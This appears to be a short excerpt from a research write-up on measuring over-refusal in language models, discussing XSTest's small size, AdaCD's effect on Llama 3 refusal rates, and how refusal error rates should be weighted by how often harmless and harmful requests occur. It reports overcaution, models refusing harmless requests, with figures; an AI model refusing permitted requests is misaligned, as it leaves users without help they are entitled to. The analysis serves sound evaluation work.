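XSTest alone is too small to measure subtle differences in current models. AdaCD lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on the safe half from 5.2% to 1.6%, or from 13 prompts to four. On the unsafe half, the difference between 99.5% and 100% is one answer.

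The two error rates must also be weighted by how often each kind of request occurs. Always adding the refusal contrast raised refusals by 18.5 percentage points on harmless requests and by 0.37 points on harmful ones. If both kinds were equally common, the model would refuse about 50 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refused. If harmless requests were 100 times as common as harmful ones, it would refuse about 5,000 more.
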